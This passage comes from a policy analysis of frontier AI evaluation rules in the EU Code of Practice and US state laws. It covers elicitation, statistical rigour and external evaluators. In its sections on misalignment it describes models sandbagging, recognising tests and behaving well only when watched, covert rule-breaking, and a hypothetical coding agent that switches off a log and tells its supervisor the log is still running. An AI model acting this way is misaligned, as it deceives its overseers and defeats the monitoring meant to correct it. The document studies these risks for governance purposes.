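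Zhu proposes that developers list each material change to a commitment and say whether the change strengthens or weakens it. This would take little effort, and an auditor would no longer have to treat the latest version as if it had always been the standard. The list would not stop a developer from weakening its framework.

### Flexibility, and who sets the standard

The best argument for the framework duty is that testing methods change faster than statutes. If a legislature had written the good tests of 2023 into law, developers would now be running some whose results reveal little about their models. Amending the law is slow, and New York took nine months to get from the first RAISE Act to the final one. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for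 a technology that moves faster than prescriptive rules. Newsom had made a similar point when he vetoed SB 1047, writing that any effective framework "needs to keep pace with the technology itself" (quoted in a California Assembly analysis).

Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues argue in a Carnegie Endowment report that what companies disclose under the "trust but verify" approach should give officials evidence for writing better rules later. On this view, a vague framework is a problem for the officials who implement the law. They say California still has to choose the right level of detail.

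Critics reply that companies are setting the standard by which the state will judge them. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) adds that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and must depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. It quotes Newsom himself saying that the law "does a little, not enough". Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) similarly calls SB 53 "foundational but limited" and questions whether disclosure is an adequate response to catastrophic risk.

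The flexibility argument is convincing against a law that names specific tests. It is much weaker against a general duty to test well, such as those in Article 55 and SB 1047. Both left the method open but held the developer to an outside standard, "state of the art" in Article 55 and "reasonable care" in SB 1047. The enacted state laws dropped that outside standard, though they could have kept one and stayed flexible.

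A practical reply is that somebody has to decide what the state of the art is, and the company under investigation will often employ the people who know most about it. The EU has an AI Office and a Code to help with this, but a state attorney general would have to argue the point in court with hired experts. Starting with disclosure was a sensible way to learn when few agreed testing methods existed. Relying on it becomes harder to defend as methods improve and developers show how readily they rewrite their promises.

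California may now be changing its approach. In November 2026, its Government Operations Agency recommended that the state, instead of the companies, set baseline standards for all AI developers. Companies would also have to undergo independent safety testing throughout training, development and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Gillian Hadfield, who co-wrote "Frontier AI Regulation" in 2023, was one of the four experts who advised on the recommendations. The legislature would still have to pass a bill, and the bill would have to assign an institution to decide which tests are good enough and revise that decision as models improve.

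## How the EU code of practice requires models to be evaluated

Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers to evaluate their most capable models with state-of-the-art methods but does not specify what such an evaluation involves. The Code's chapter on safety and security, which goes much further than any of the American laws, supplies much of the detail, including who should run the tests and how hard they should try to draw out a model's abilities.

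### What signing means

Thirteen independent experts drafted the Code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Signing is voluntary. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that following the Code is an adequate way to show compliance with the Act. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. A developer that doesn't sign has the same duties under Article 55 and must prove by other means that it meets them.

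CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, overstates this benefit by calling it a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will assume that a company following the Code complies with the Act. As Samwald, Bengio and colleagues write in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance", so the AI Office could still find that a signatory has broken Article 55. CSET is more persuasive in arguing that the Code gives companies that don't sign a good idea of how thorough the regulator will expect their own methods to be.

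The Commission lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the others are small companies that the safety chapter does not apply to. The drafters' statement in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* assumed that only about 5 to 15 developers would have models with systemic risk.

Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show compliance on transparency and copyright in some other way. In a statement quoted in The Star's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025), it called other requirements in the Act and the Code "profoundly detrimental to innovation". Meta did not sign any chapter. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said the Code could slow AI progress in Europe, according to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*.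 The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai are not on the list of signatories either. Meta and these three developers have all released model weights openly, so some of the models that attackers can most easily modify come from companies that have not signed the Code.

### From a list of risks to an estimate

A signatory must carry out a full risk assessment at least before it puts a model on the EU market. Between full assessments, it runs lighter checks, often automated, which do not have to meet the Code's detailed standards for testing.

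The full assessment starts with identifying risks. Every signatory must include four: weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. To find other risks, the developer considers the model's capabilities, its tendencies, and its "affordances", which are features of its setting such as access to tools or the amount of human oversight. The developer then writes scenarios for each risk, such as a criminal group using the model to break into a hospital's network and lock the patient records until the hospital pays.

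Risk modelling breaks a scenario into the steps that lead to harm. Criminals attacking a hospital for money, for example, have to choose the hospital, find a weakness in its software, write code that exploits it, avoid detection and collect the money. The developer decides what to test by working out which of these steps the model would make easier. If criminals can already buy the exploit code cheaply, a model that writes it adds little risk, but a model that searches thousands of hospitals for weaknesses might add a great deal.

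The developer must gather relevant evidence from outside the model, such as scientific literature, records of past incidents, expert interviews and the performance of rival models, and use it when designing the tests.

The evaluations themselves can take many forms. Some of the methods listed in the Code are familiar, such as benchmarks and red-teaming. Others need explanation:

- A human uplift study compares how well people do a task with and without the model's help.
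- A "model organism" is a model that researchers have deliberately given a dangerous trait, so that they can study it.
- A proxy evaluation replaces classified material, such as details of a nuclear weapon, with a harmless task of similar difficulty.

Developers can choose among these methods, but they must include some open-ended testing to look for behaviour that nobody predicted.

Finally, the developer estimates the probability and severity of harm. It could report, for example, a 1 to 5 per cent chance of an attack that costs €10 million to €50 million, or it could call the risk "moderate", since the Code allows purely qualitative scores. This is probably the weakest step in the process. A test can show that a model solves half of a set of hacking challenges, but estimating the probability of an attack on a hospital from that result takes a lot of judgement. The Code requires "state-of-the-art"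 estimation methods without naming any, and two developers could use "moderate" for very different levels of risk.

The stages also overlap. As CSET points out, risk modelling should shape the tests, and monitoring after release should feed into later risk estimates. The developer compares its estimates with limits it set beforehand. If the risk is too high, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment.

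### What makes a test rigorous

Appendix 3 sets the standards for evaluations in the full assessment. Every evaluation must have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility.

Internal validity means that the result is accurate for the test as it was run. A developer can show this by using enough tasks, keeping test questions out of the training data, repeating the test under different conditions and reading the model's outputs closely. When people grade the answers, the developer can avoid telling them which model wrote each one.

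The number of tasks matters more than it might seem. If a model solves a share p of n independent tasks, the 95 per cent margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

A model that solves 5 out of 10 tasks scores 50 per cent, with a margin of about 31 percentage points either way. That result could come from a model that succeeds a quarter of the time or one that succeeds three quarters of the time. With 50 out of 100, the margin falls to about 10 points. The Code mentions sample size and statistical significance as ways to show internal validity, but it sets no minimum.

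External validity means that a test result is a good guide to the model's behaviour outside the test. A model might do well on short hacking puzzles and still fail against a real company with thousands of machines and no hint that a weakness exists. The developer can document how the test differs from the real setting and vary the test environment. Anderljung and colleagues had complained in 2023 that evaluation results were not strongly connected to dangerous capabilities. The Code now requires that connection, although researchers still have to work out how to establish it for many risks.

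An evaluation is reproducible if other researchers can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. Publishing all the materials would help rivals train their models to do well on the test, and could help criminals. A developer can instead share the materials securely with the AI Office or have an independent party repeat the evaluation.

### Drawing out what the model can do

A developer must use elicitation techniques that are at least state of the art. The examples in Appendix 3 include more computing time for each answer, better prompts, fine-tuning, tools, and scaffolding (software that lets a model work through a long task in steps).

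At a minimum, the code requires evaluators to elicit the model's abilities as effectively as the misusers in the risk scenario could, and to test the model the way the developer expects customers to use it. For example, a developer that plans to sell a coding agent with access to a terminal must test the model as an agent with that access. If it plans to publish the weights, it should assume that attackers will fine-tune them.

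The level of effort in testing depends on which misusers the developer has in mind. The Code doesn't specify their skills, time or budget, so a developer that imagines amateurs can justify a much weaker test than one that imagines professionals. The Code is more precise about people who might steal model weights. Its glossary describes outside attackers as comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million.

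Evaluators must also reduce the risk that the model deceives them. A model may recognise a test and deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. Fine-tuning can help uncover this, because a model that underperforms when prompted may still show the ability after some training on correct answers. Evaluators can also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer, though this may not reflect how the model actually reached that answer.

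Safeguards need separate tests. Testing a model without safeguards shows what it can do, while attacking the protected version shows how easily a user could get at those abilities. The more the developer's case for release relies on safeguards, the more thoroughly it must test them. Refusals to discuss pathogens hardly matter if the model has almost no knowledge of them, but if it could guide a novice through making one, the case depends almost entirely on the safeguards, and the developer must test them against jailbreaking, fine-tuning and similar attacks.

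### Who runs the tests, and with what

Appendix 3 requires evaluation teams to combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk. It suggests three kinds of qualification: a relevant PhD, recognised publications or equivalent experience; having designed a peer-reviewed or widely used test for the risk; or three years' work in a directly relevant field.

The team also needs enough time to design, run, debug and analyse the tests. The Code gives 20 business days as an example of an appropriate period for most risks and methods. That is a substantial commitment for a company trying to release a model before a competitor. The developer must also provide enough computing power for long and repeated runs, and enough engineers to find bugs or refusals that artificially lower the score.

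Evaluators get much more access to the model than customers do. Where appropriate, this includes the version with the fewest safeguards, the chain of thought and the model's internal activity while it computes an answer. Because this access could lead to a leak, the developer must add suitable security.

These standards apply to the developer's own staff and to the external evaluators that a signatory must normally also involve. The only other figure in Appendix 3 is for a public call open for 20 business days, given as an example of how to search for external evaluators. All the figures are illustrations, so a developer could defend a shorter test if it had a reason for it.

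### A cyber evaluation that passes and one that fails

Suppose a developer is about to release a coding agent that can run commands on a computer. In the developer's risk scenario, a criminal gang with several competent programmers uses the agent to break into company networks. The developer borrows a danger level from the *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) by METR, the evaluation group that began as ARC Evals. A model reaches this level if, after elicitation, it can solve offensive cyber challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours, with 50 per cent reliability. METR notes that the Code does not prescribe this level.

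In the weak version of the test, one engineer takes 40 puzzles from an old public hacking competition and gives the model planned for release one attempt at each, without tools. The model solves four, and the developer reports that it is far below the danger level.

This evaluation fails on almost every count. Solutions to the puzzles are online, so the model may have seen them in training, which would make the score too high. The release version refuses some requests, which makes the score too low. The gang would also have tools and could try again after a failure. The puzzles take an expert about an hour, so they are weak evidence about eight-hour attacks. Since some of these errors raise the score and others lower it, nobody can tell whether 10 per cent is too high or too low.

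In the strong version, the team includes a specialist in model evaluation and an experienced penetration tester, someone companies pay to attack their systems. Over several weeks they write 60 new challenges set in simulated company networks with realistic defences. Experts solve each one to check that it takes about eight hours, or about 480 hours in total. The team tests a version of the model that has no safeguards and has been fine-tuned for hacking. They give it the product's own tools and others that criminals could add. They increase the computing budget until the score stops improving, then check the outputs for software bugs, refusals and signs of sandbagging.

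The model solves 33 of the 60 challenges, or 55 per cent. With a margin of error of about 13 points, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 42 to 68 per cent. This doesn't prove that the model has reached the danger level, but the Code requires the developer to apply a safety margin when judging the result, so treating the model as below the level would be hard to defend. Other specialists then try to break the safeguards on the release version, because the case for release now depends on them.

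The weak test could still serve as one of the lighter checks between full assessments. Its defects matter when the developer uses it as evidence that the model is safe to release.

### What changed between the drafts

The first draft of the Code came out on 14 November 2024, according to CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. The second followed on 19 December and the third on 11 March 2025. The largest change to the evaluation rules was the removal of numerical targets. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* had proposed many of them as "key performance indicators", which its drafters described as preliminary.

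| Subject | Second draft, December 2024 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of "state of the art" | Methods that most AI safety researchers would accept as among the best | "The forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology", beyond best practice |
| Validity | Target: 75% of evaluations have high internal and external validity | A requirement for every evaluation in the full assessment, with no target |
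| Reproduction | Target: someone has reproduced half of the evaluations for the highest risks | Evaluations must be reproducible, but nobody has to reproduce them |
| Portability to other developers' models | Target: 25% of evaluations, for larger companies | No requirement |
| Uncertainty | Target: reported for 100% of evaluations | Statistical measures are one way to show validity |
| Elicitation effort | Target for the highest risks: 75% of the engineering hours of the largest non-safety project | No figure; match misusers and expected use |
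| Sandbagging | Strive to use methods that minimise it | Use methods that minimise it |
| Tests of safeguards | No separate measure among the rules on evidence | A separate section, including tests under attack |
| Time for evaluators | "Enough time" | 20 business days, as an example |

LexisNexis (2025) reported that the third draft removed the indicators and gave developers more freedom in how they meet the Code's aims. In the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025), the chairs stressed balancing clear commitments with flexibility. The number of safety commitments fell from 19 in the second draft to 16 in the third and 10 in the final text, but much of the drop came from merging commitments.

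It was right to drop some of the targets. If a company's largest ordinary project took 100,000 engineering hours, the elicitation target would have implied 75,000 hours of work, even if the last 50,000 revealed nothing. A developer could also have met the validity target by adding many easy, well-run tests to a report whose most important test was poor.

The target for uncertainty was different because reporting a margin of error takes almost no effort, and a regulator can see at once whether it is there. The target for reproduction would have taken more resources to meet but would have given outsiders a check on the most important results. Dropping both targets weakened the Code without making it much more flexible.

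Other cuts attracted less attention. The second draft contained a commitment to share good testing methods and tools with other developers, while the final text only recognises the advantages of cooperation. The draft also called for a review of every evaluation method at least every six months, to remove those that no longer worked. It recommended testing in major European languages where relevant, but Appendix 3 does not mention languages. This omission weakens testing for manipulation, since a model's safeguards may work better in English than in Hungarian.

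The final text is stronger on sandbagging, safeguards, and evaluators' qualifications and access. The second draft had only a commitment to "working towards" deeper access for more evaluators. The drafters generally replaced measurable targets with broader duties. A regulator that knows the subject well could apply these duties more strictly, but they are easier to evade if the regulator lacks that knowledge.

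### How Appendix 3 compares with the 2023 proposals

The Code now contains much of what Shevlane and colleagues wanted from a good evaluation, including broad searches for harmful behaviour and precautions against models that behave well only when tested. Appendix 3 also goes further than the 2023 paper in setting out the time, staff and computing power that evaluators need.

The Code is more cautious than the paper about examining a model's internal workings. Appendix 3 gives evaluators access to the model's internal activity "as appropriate" but does not require them to analyse it. This is reasonable while the methods for doing so are immature, and the state-of-the-art standard could require them once they work reliably.

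The Code does not adopt the 2023 suggestion to keep some tests private. It treats keeping test data out of training as a sign that a test is valid, but a developer that writes its own tests can still train on very similar tasks. Only a test that the developer has never seen would fully solve this problem.

Appendix 3 also does not adopt the suggestion that internal evaluators work separately from the people building the model, but another part of the Code encourages something similar. A company can satisfy the rules on responsibility partly by putting risk assessment under an executive who does not also run research or products.

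### What developers report doing

The Code went well beyond normal practice when it came out. CSET cited a review that found that fewer than half of the companies reviewed reported substantive testing for dangers such as biological or cyber terrorism.

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, compared eight developers' published accounts of elicitation with Appendix 3. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind gave details. Anthropic, for example, had run its weapons tests on versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 without the usual refusals, and had improved its prompts by studying the model's failures. OpenAI reported similar techniques for GPT-5 but did not say which ones it had used in which evaluations.

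The institute found no mention of elicitation for the models from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. Of these five, only xAI had signed the chapter, and its model, Grok-4, came out in July 2025, shortly before the duties applied. A company may also have done elicitation without mentioning it in public documents, since under the Code the full results go to the AI Office.

Even the detailed accounts are hard to compare. Anthropic reported results for five attempts at each task in a virology test, OpenAI for twelve in hacking challenges, and Google DeepMind for between 10 and 50 in its cybersecurity tests. If a model has a probability p of success on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

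1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 23 per cent over five attempts, 46 per cent over twelve and 92 per cent over fifty. The same model could look harmless or dangerous depending on the number of attempts, which the Code leaves to the developer. The right number depends on the scenario. A hacker can often retry with little effort, but someone following faulty laboratory instructions may waste weeks on each attempt.

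Developers can't meet the code's requirements just by running well-known public tests. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) used language models to match 194,955 questions from widely used benchmarks with the capabilities and tendencies of concern to the EU. None of the questions covered evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. Signatories have to build their own tests for these or find more specialised ones. Outsiders have since begun to help. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) includes tests for all four of the risks that signatories must assess.

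Signing the Code is a poor guide to how open a company is. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, compared 39 models. Those from signatories averaged 27.6 for transparency, against 26.3 for the rest. The scores cover matters such as training data and energy use, not the quality of safety tests. In July 2026 OpenAI described how its practices align with the Code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*), but an outsider would need to see the underlying tests to judge whether they meet Appendix 3.

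### Who decides what is "appropriate"?

The chapter repeatedly uses the words "appropriate" and "state of the art", which critics think leave too much to the companies' discretion. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that the AI Office is enforcing definitions that developers partly set themselves. Developers decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and she writes that nobody compels them to disclose that these are decisions. She proposes a public classification of such choices to make them visible without dictating them.

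The Code's glossary supports part of her criticism. An "appropriate" method can be one that follows best practice, which means whatever developers of these models accept as the best way to assess and reduce the risks. If all the leading companies tested badly in the same way, their method could count as best practice. The second draft had defined the state of the art by the opinion of most AI safety researchers, which would have made the standard more independent of the companies.

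The requirement for state-of-the-art evaluations is a partial answer, because the glossary places the state of the art beyond best practice. A developer cannot defend an evaluation just by showing that its competitors do the same. When a company or university develops a better method, other developers have to match it. This works well as long as somebody keeps improving the methods and sharing them, which is another reason to regret the loss of the commitment to do so.

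Martino Lena's point about disclosure also applies less to signatories than to other developers. The Code requires signatories to record key decisions in their risk assessments and to justify their choice of method if the AI Office asks. The public cannot see these records, so her proposal would still add something.

Much now depends on how the AI Office interprets the Code's terms. The Code's chairs and vice-chairs recommended regular reviews, perhaps every two years, and continuing guidance on how to comply. The Office chairs a taskforce of signatories meant to help ensure the Code is applied consistently. It has also held a workshop on the qualifications and independence of external evaluators, which the European Commission describes in *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The Office sent developers its first formal requests for information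 on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

The AI Office could also revive an idea from the code's second draft. Under that draft, a method would not have counted as state of the art if the AI Office had listed it as insufficiently rigorous. Such a list could exclude a leaked benchmark or a test that every new model passes, while leaving developers free to choose among better methods.

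## Testing for misaligned behaviour and loss of control

The Code's rules on elicitation are easiest to apply to abilities, such as hacking. In 2023, Shevlane and colleagues proposed alignment evaluations alongside tests of ability, and Anderljung and colleagues called for tests of controllability. Alignment and controllability both concern how a model tends to behave. Lawmakers almost everywhere took up the concern behind these proposals, but they seldom required testing for it.

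| Text | What it covers | What a developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Ability to evade human control "through means of deception or obfuscation" | Report results on self-replication, if it has run such tests |
| EU AI Act, Recital 110 | "Unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" | Consider the risk; no alignment test named |
| The Code | Loss of control, with a list of harmful tendencies | Test for the risk, by ability, tendency or both |
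| State laws, definition of catastrophic risk | A model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" | Consider the risk |
| State laws, framework duty | A model "circumventing oversight mechanisms" during internal use | Consider the risk and publish how |
| State laws, incident duty | A model that deceives its developer to get around controls | Report the incident |

"State laws" here means SB 53, the amended RAISE Act and the Illinois Act.

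### Ability in the order, control in the recital

Biden's executive order included evading human control in its definition of the models it covered. The definition was based on how well a model could do this, so a model able to evade oversight met it even if it had never shown any inclination to do so. Self-replication, the closest item on the order's list of test results to report, is also an ability. The order did not clearly require companies to report what they had learned about a model's inclinations, such as resistance to being shut down.

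Recital 110 of the AI Act comes closer to the 2023 proposals because it mentions alignment. The recital creates no duty, but it helps to interpret "systemic risk" in Article 55, so a developer can hardly leave loss of control out of its risk assessment. Article 55 also requires developers to evaluate their models for such risks, but it doesn't specify whether they must test how a model tends to behave or only what it is able to do.

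### The Code's list of tendencies

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* describes loss of control as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and every signatory must assess this risk. The Code also lists ten "propensities", or tendencies, that can contribute to a systemic risk. Several match what Shevlane and colleagues wanted alignment evaluations to look for, including power-seeking, harmful resistance to a change of goals, and collusion with other AI systems. Others are everyday faults, such as invented facts and unreliable performance, which Anderljung and colleagues had put under controllability. Neither 2023 paper includes the entry "lawlessness", which means acting without reasonable regard to the legal duties that a person in the same position would have.

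The Code is the only text here that requires a test aimed at loss of control, because signatories must run state-of-the-art evaluations for each risk they identify. But those evaluations assess the model's "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects", so a developer could test only whether its model can copy itself to another computer, find that it can't, and argue that this is enough. That argument is reasonable for a weak model. If a model can copy itself, though, an evaluation that didn't also test whether it will would be hard to call state of the art.

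The Code's rules on risk tiers also focus on capabilities. A signatory must define measurable tiers for loss of control in terms of capabilities, and "may additionally" include propensities. A company can therefore set its danger level by what the model can do, without stating how much deceptive behaviour it would accept.

Other parts of the Code give the AI Office more information. The Model Report must describe the model's propensities and how the developer intends the model to behave, including the principles it should follow, how it should rank conflicting instructions, and what it should refuse. Without such a statement, nobody outside the company could tell whether a surprising action was a failure or a design choice. The developer must also describe the limits of its safeguards. The Code notes, for instance, that training a model on examples of bad behaviour may make later bad behaviour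 harder to detect.

One of the alignment behaviours that Shevlane and colleagues listed in 2023, resistance to malicious users, did become a firm testing duty. The Code treats it as a safeguard and requires developers to test it with attacks such as jailbreaking. Refusals are much easier to test than hidden goals, because the evaluator knows which request the model should refuse and can see whether it did.

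### Evasion and deception in the state laws

*California SB 53* (2025) lists a model "evading the control" of its developer or user as the third route to catastrophic risk, after weapons and unsupervised crimes. The evasion counts only if it could contribute to harm above the law's thresholds for casualties or damage. Large developers must explain in their frameworks how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, but they can do this without running an alignment evaluation. The clause on developers' own thresholds refers only to "capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk", so they need not set thresholds for a model's tendencies.

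The second set of clauses requires frontier developers to report certain incidents, including a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. They must also report a model's use of deception to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, even if nobody is hurt, but only if the deception happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

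The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's act have the same clauses. None of the three defines "evading" or "loss of control". "Evading" suggests that the model works around a restriction, while "loss of control" could also include a fault that makes it fail to respond to a stop command.

A developer's coding agent, used inside the company, might switch off a log that is slowing its work, then tell its supervisor that the log is still running. It would have deceived its developer and subverted monitoring outside a test. The developer would have to report this only if it showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. Switching off a log of a test server's temperature would be little evidence of that. But if the log recorded who had access to the model's weights, the developer would struggle to argue that the risk had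 not materially increased.

The incident clause does not apply if the agent does the same thing in a simulation that researchers built to tempt it. This exception makes sense because companies that search harder for deception will find more of it, and a duty to report every instance they found would discourage them from searching. If the simulation was part of an assessment under a large developer's framework, the developer must still include a summary of the results in its transparency report.

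The exception nonetheless reverses the 2023 proposal. Shevlane and colleagues described incident reporting as a way for developers to share worrying evaluation results with regulators, outsiders and each other. They suggested that rivals share alignment problems more freely than capability results, because capability results could reveal who is ahead. Under the state laws, a developer that finds deception in a test designed to elicit it does not have to report it as an incident, even if the result is alarming.

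The clause has two other gaps. It covers deception of the developer but not of customers, who will often supervise agents. And a company that monitors its models poorly may never discover anything to report.

### No accepted measure

A single success in a test can show that a model has a capability, such as breaking into a well-defended network. Shevlane and colleagues expected alignment evaluations to be harder to build than capability tests, because they have to support a claim that the model will not do something, across more situations than anyone can list.

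Even the simplest version of the problem needs a lot of evidence. If a model behaves well in all of n independent tests, the 95 per cent upper limit on its rate of misbehaviour is roughly

3 / n

If an agent never misbehaves in 3,000 tests, its true rate of misbehaviour could still be as high as 0.1 per cent. At that rate, an agent that handles a million tasks a day would misbehave about a thousand times daily. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use, which is the assumption most in doubt.

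Staged temptations can cover only a limited range of situations, so Shevlane and colleagues proposed using AI systems to write large numbers of tests, and studying why good behaviour in one setting does or doesn't carry over to another. They also wanted to measure how goal-directed a model is, including whether a chatbot has picked up aims its developer didn't intend.

These tests do not give a legislature a number to write into a statute. Anderljung and colleagues listed measures of controllability that ranged from users' satisfaction with answers to a model's ability to deceive its evaluators, and there is no obvious way to combine them. They thought these tests might be harder than capability tests and called the field an open area of research. A failure can also be ambiguous, since a model that lies in a contrived scenario may be role-playing.

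### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell a test from real use could behave well only in the test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models whether each of 1,000 prompts and transcripts, drawn from 61 datasets, came from an evaluation or from real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, meaning that, given one transcript of each kind, it would rate the test as more likely to be a test 83 per cent of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and the human comparison group scored 0.92. Models did better on transcripts of agents at work than on chats, which is a concern because agents have the most opportunity to cause harm.

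That experiment asked the models directly, so it doesn't show whether they raise the question unprompted or whether the answer changes what they do. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) provide evidence on both points in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a study by the evaluation group Apollo Research and OpenAI. They looked for covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly in a test, in 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments. Training against such behaviour cut the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 from 13 to 0.4 per cent.

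The researchers could not rule out that part of the fall in covert actions came from the models getting better at recognising tests. The models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested, and the researchers found causal evidence that this awareness made covert actions rarer and that its absence made them more common.

Anthropic had the same problem with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. According to the model's system card, which reports its safety tests, the model voiced suspicion that it was being tested in about 13 per cent of conversations with an automated auditor. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with that suspicion, the model misbehaved more in some tests.

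These are models from 2025, and Bengio and colleagues found in their 2026 synthesis that the problem had become more common. A simple model shows why more testing does not solve it. Let r be the rate of misbehaviour when a model takes a situation to be real, and a the share of tests it recognises. If it always behaves well in the tests it recognises, evaluators will measure

r × (1 − a)

If a model's true rate of misbehaviour is 5 per cent, but it recognises 80 per cent of tests and behaves well in those, the measured rate is 1 per cent. Running ten times as many tests of the same kind would make the 1 per cent estimate more precise, but no closer to the true rate.

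The Code deals with deception during tests more directly than any other text. Its definition of deception includes a model's "detecting that it is being evaluated and under-performing", and signatories must use techniques that minimise the risk of deception during tests. Fine-tuning can help reveal hidden abilities, but it works less well for tendencies because further training may change the tendency evaluators want to measure. More realistic tests, monitoring in actual use and examination of the model's internal activity are better options, though none can yet establish that a model is safe.

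### Should the law require alignment tests?

The case for leaving tests of a model's tendencies out of the law begins with the rule of thumb from Shevlane and colleagues that developers should judge a model's danger by its capabilities and assume misuse or misalignment. A law built on capability thresholds applies this rule, so there is no need to measure the model's tendencies. A model that cannot copy itself or defeat its monitors also poses little risk of escape, whatever it is inclined to do.

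A compulsory pass mark could also do harm. Developers would train each model until it passed, and some models would pass because they had become better at recognising the test. Shevlane and colleagues warned that even without deliberate cheating, rejecting every model that fails could, over time, favour training methods that produce deceptive models. A regulator's approval would then lead the public to trust those models.

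The opposing case starts from the same rule of thumb. Once a model has dangerous capabilities, Shevlane and colleagues wanted very strong assurance that it would behave as intended, with much of that assurance coming from alignment evaluations. A developer can use capability thresholds to determine when it needs this assurance, but not to obtain it. The state laws therefore omit alignment evaluations, the second half of the proposal, at the point where they begin to matter most. The laws also let developers rely on capability tests, which a model can recognise too, so evaluation awareness alone does not justify treating the two kinds of test so differently.

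Both arguments are sound, but they concern different duties. The first is convincing against a law that makes release depend on an alignment score, but weak against one that requires developers to look for harmful tendencies and disclose what they tried, what they found and how often the model seemed to recognise the test. The Code nearly requires this of its signatories, and would fully require it if it replaced "and/or" with "and" for models capable of evading control. The states could add a similar item to the ten subjects that a framework must cover, without waiting for researchers to agree on a score.

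## Outside evaluators and auditors

In most of the testing described so far, the developer chooses the tests, runs them and writes up the results, usually while its staff are trying to release the model. Both 2023 papers called for independent experts to scrutinise that work, and Shevlane and colleagues wanted mandatory audits of both the model and the developer's risk assessment.

### Testing a model and auditing a company

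Suppose a developer reports that its new model cannot guide a novice through making a nerve agent. An external evaluator with access to the model tries to make it do so. A compliance auditor compares the test records with the developer's safety framework to see whether staff ran the promised tests on the promised version before the release. Their findings can differ, because a company that followed all its rules may still have a dangerous model, and a company that skipped its tests may have a harmless one.

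| Text | Outside tests of the model | Outside audit of compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Not required | None |
| EU AI Act | Optional: adversarial testing can be internal or external | None |
| The Code | Required by default, with two exemptions | No yearly audit |
| SB 1047, as passed in 2024 (vetoed) | Not required | Yearly, from 2026 |
| RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Not required | None |
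| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | Not required, but large developers disclose how far outsiders took part | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in SB 53 | Yearly, from 2028 |

None of these texts requires both. Under the three state laws, a large developer's report is complete even if it truthfully says that no outsider tested the model.

### External evaluation under the Code

Appendix 3.5 of the Code requires signatories to have independent outside evaluators assess a model, in addition to their own staff. The duty applies to each risk separately, so hiring a cybersecurity firm does not meet the requirement for biological weapons. The evaluators need expertise in the risk and experience testing models. They must also have suitable information security and agree to protect any commercial secrets they see.

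The first exemption is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must either have gone through the Code's full risk assessment or have been on the market before the Code came out, and the developer must know it well. The new model must raise no materially different risk scenarios, score no higher on relevant benchmarks, and have no known feature that would increase the risk. The exemption suits a smaller, cheaper version of an existing model. But because older models can serve as the reference, a developer may be able to skip outside evaluation by comparing its model with one that no outsider has tested.

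The second exemption applies when the developer looks early for a qualified evaluator, for instance through a public call, and fails to find one. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. With so few evaluators available, some such exemption was probably unavoidable, but it is easy to abuse. A developer that offers low pay and three days of access may well get no applicants. The main safeguard is that the developer must either include the available external reports in its Model Report or explain there why an exemption applied, and the AI Office can then ask how hard the developer looked.

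External evaluators are entitled to the same standard of access, time and resources as internal teams. The developer may not store or analyse their test questions or the model's answers without permission, which helps evaluators keep their questions out of the next model's training data. This rule is the closest the Code comes to the private tests that Shevlane and colleagues suggested.

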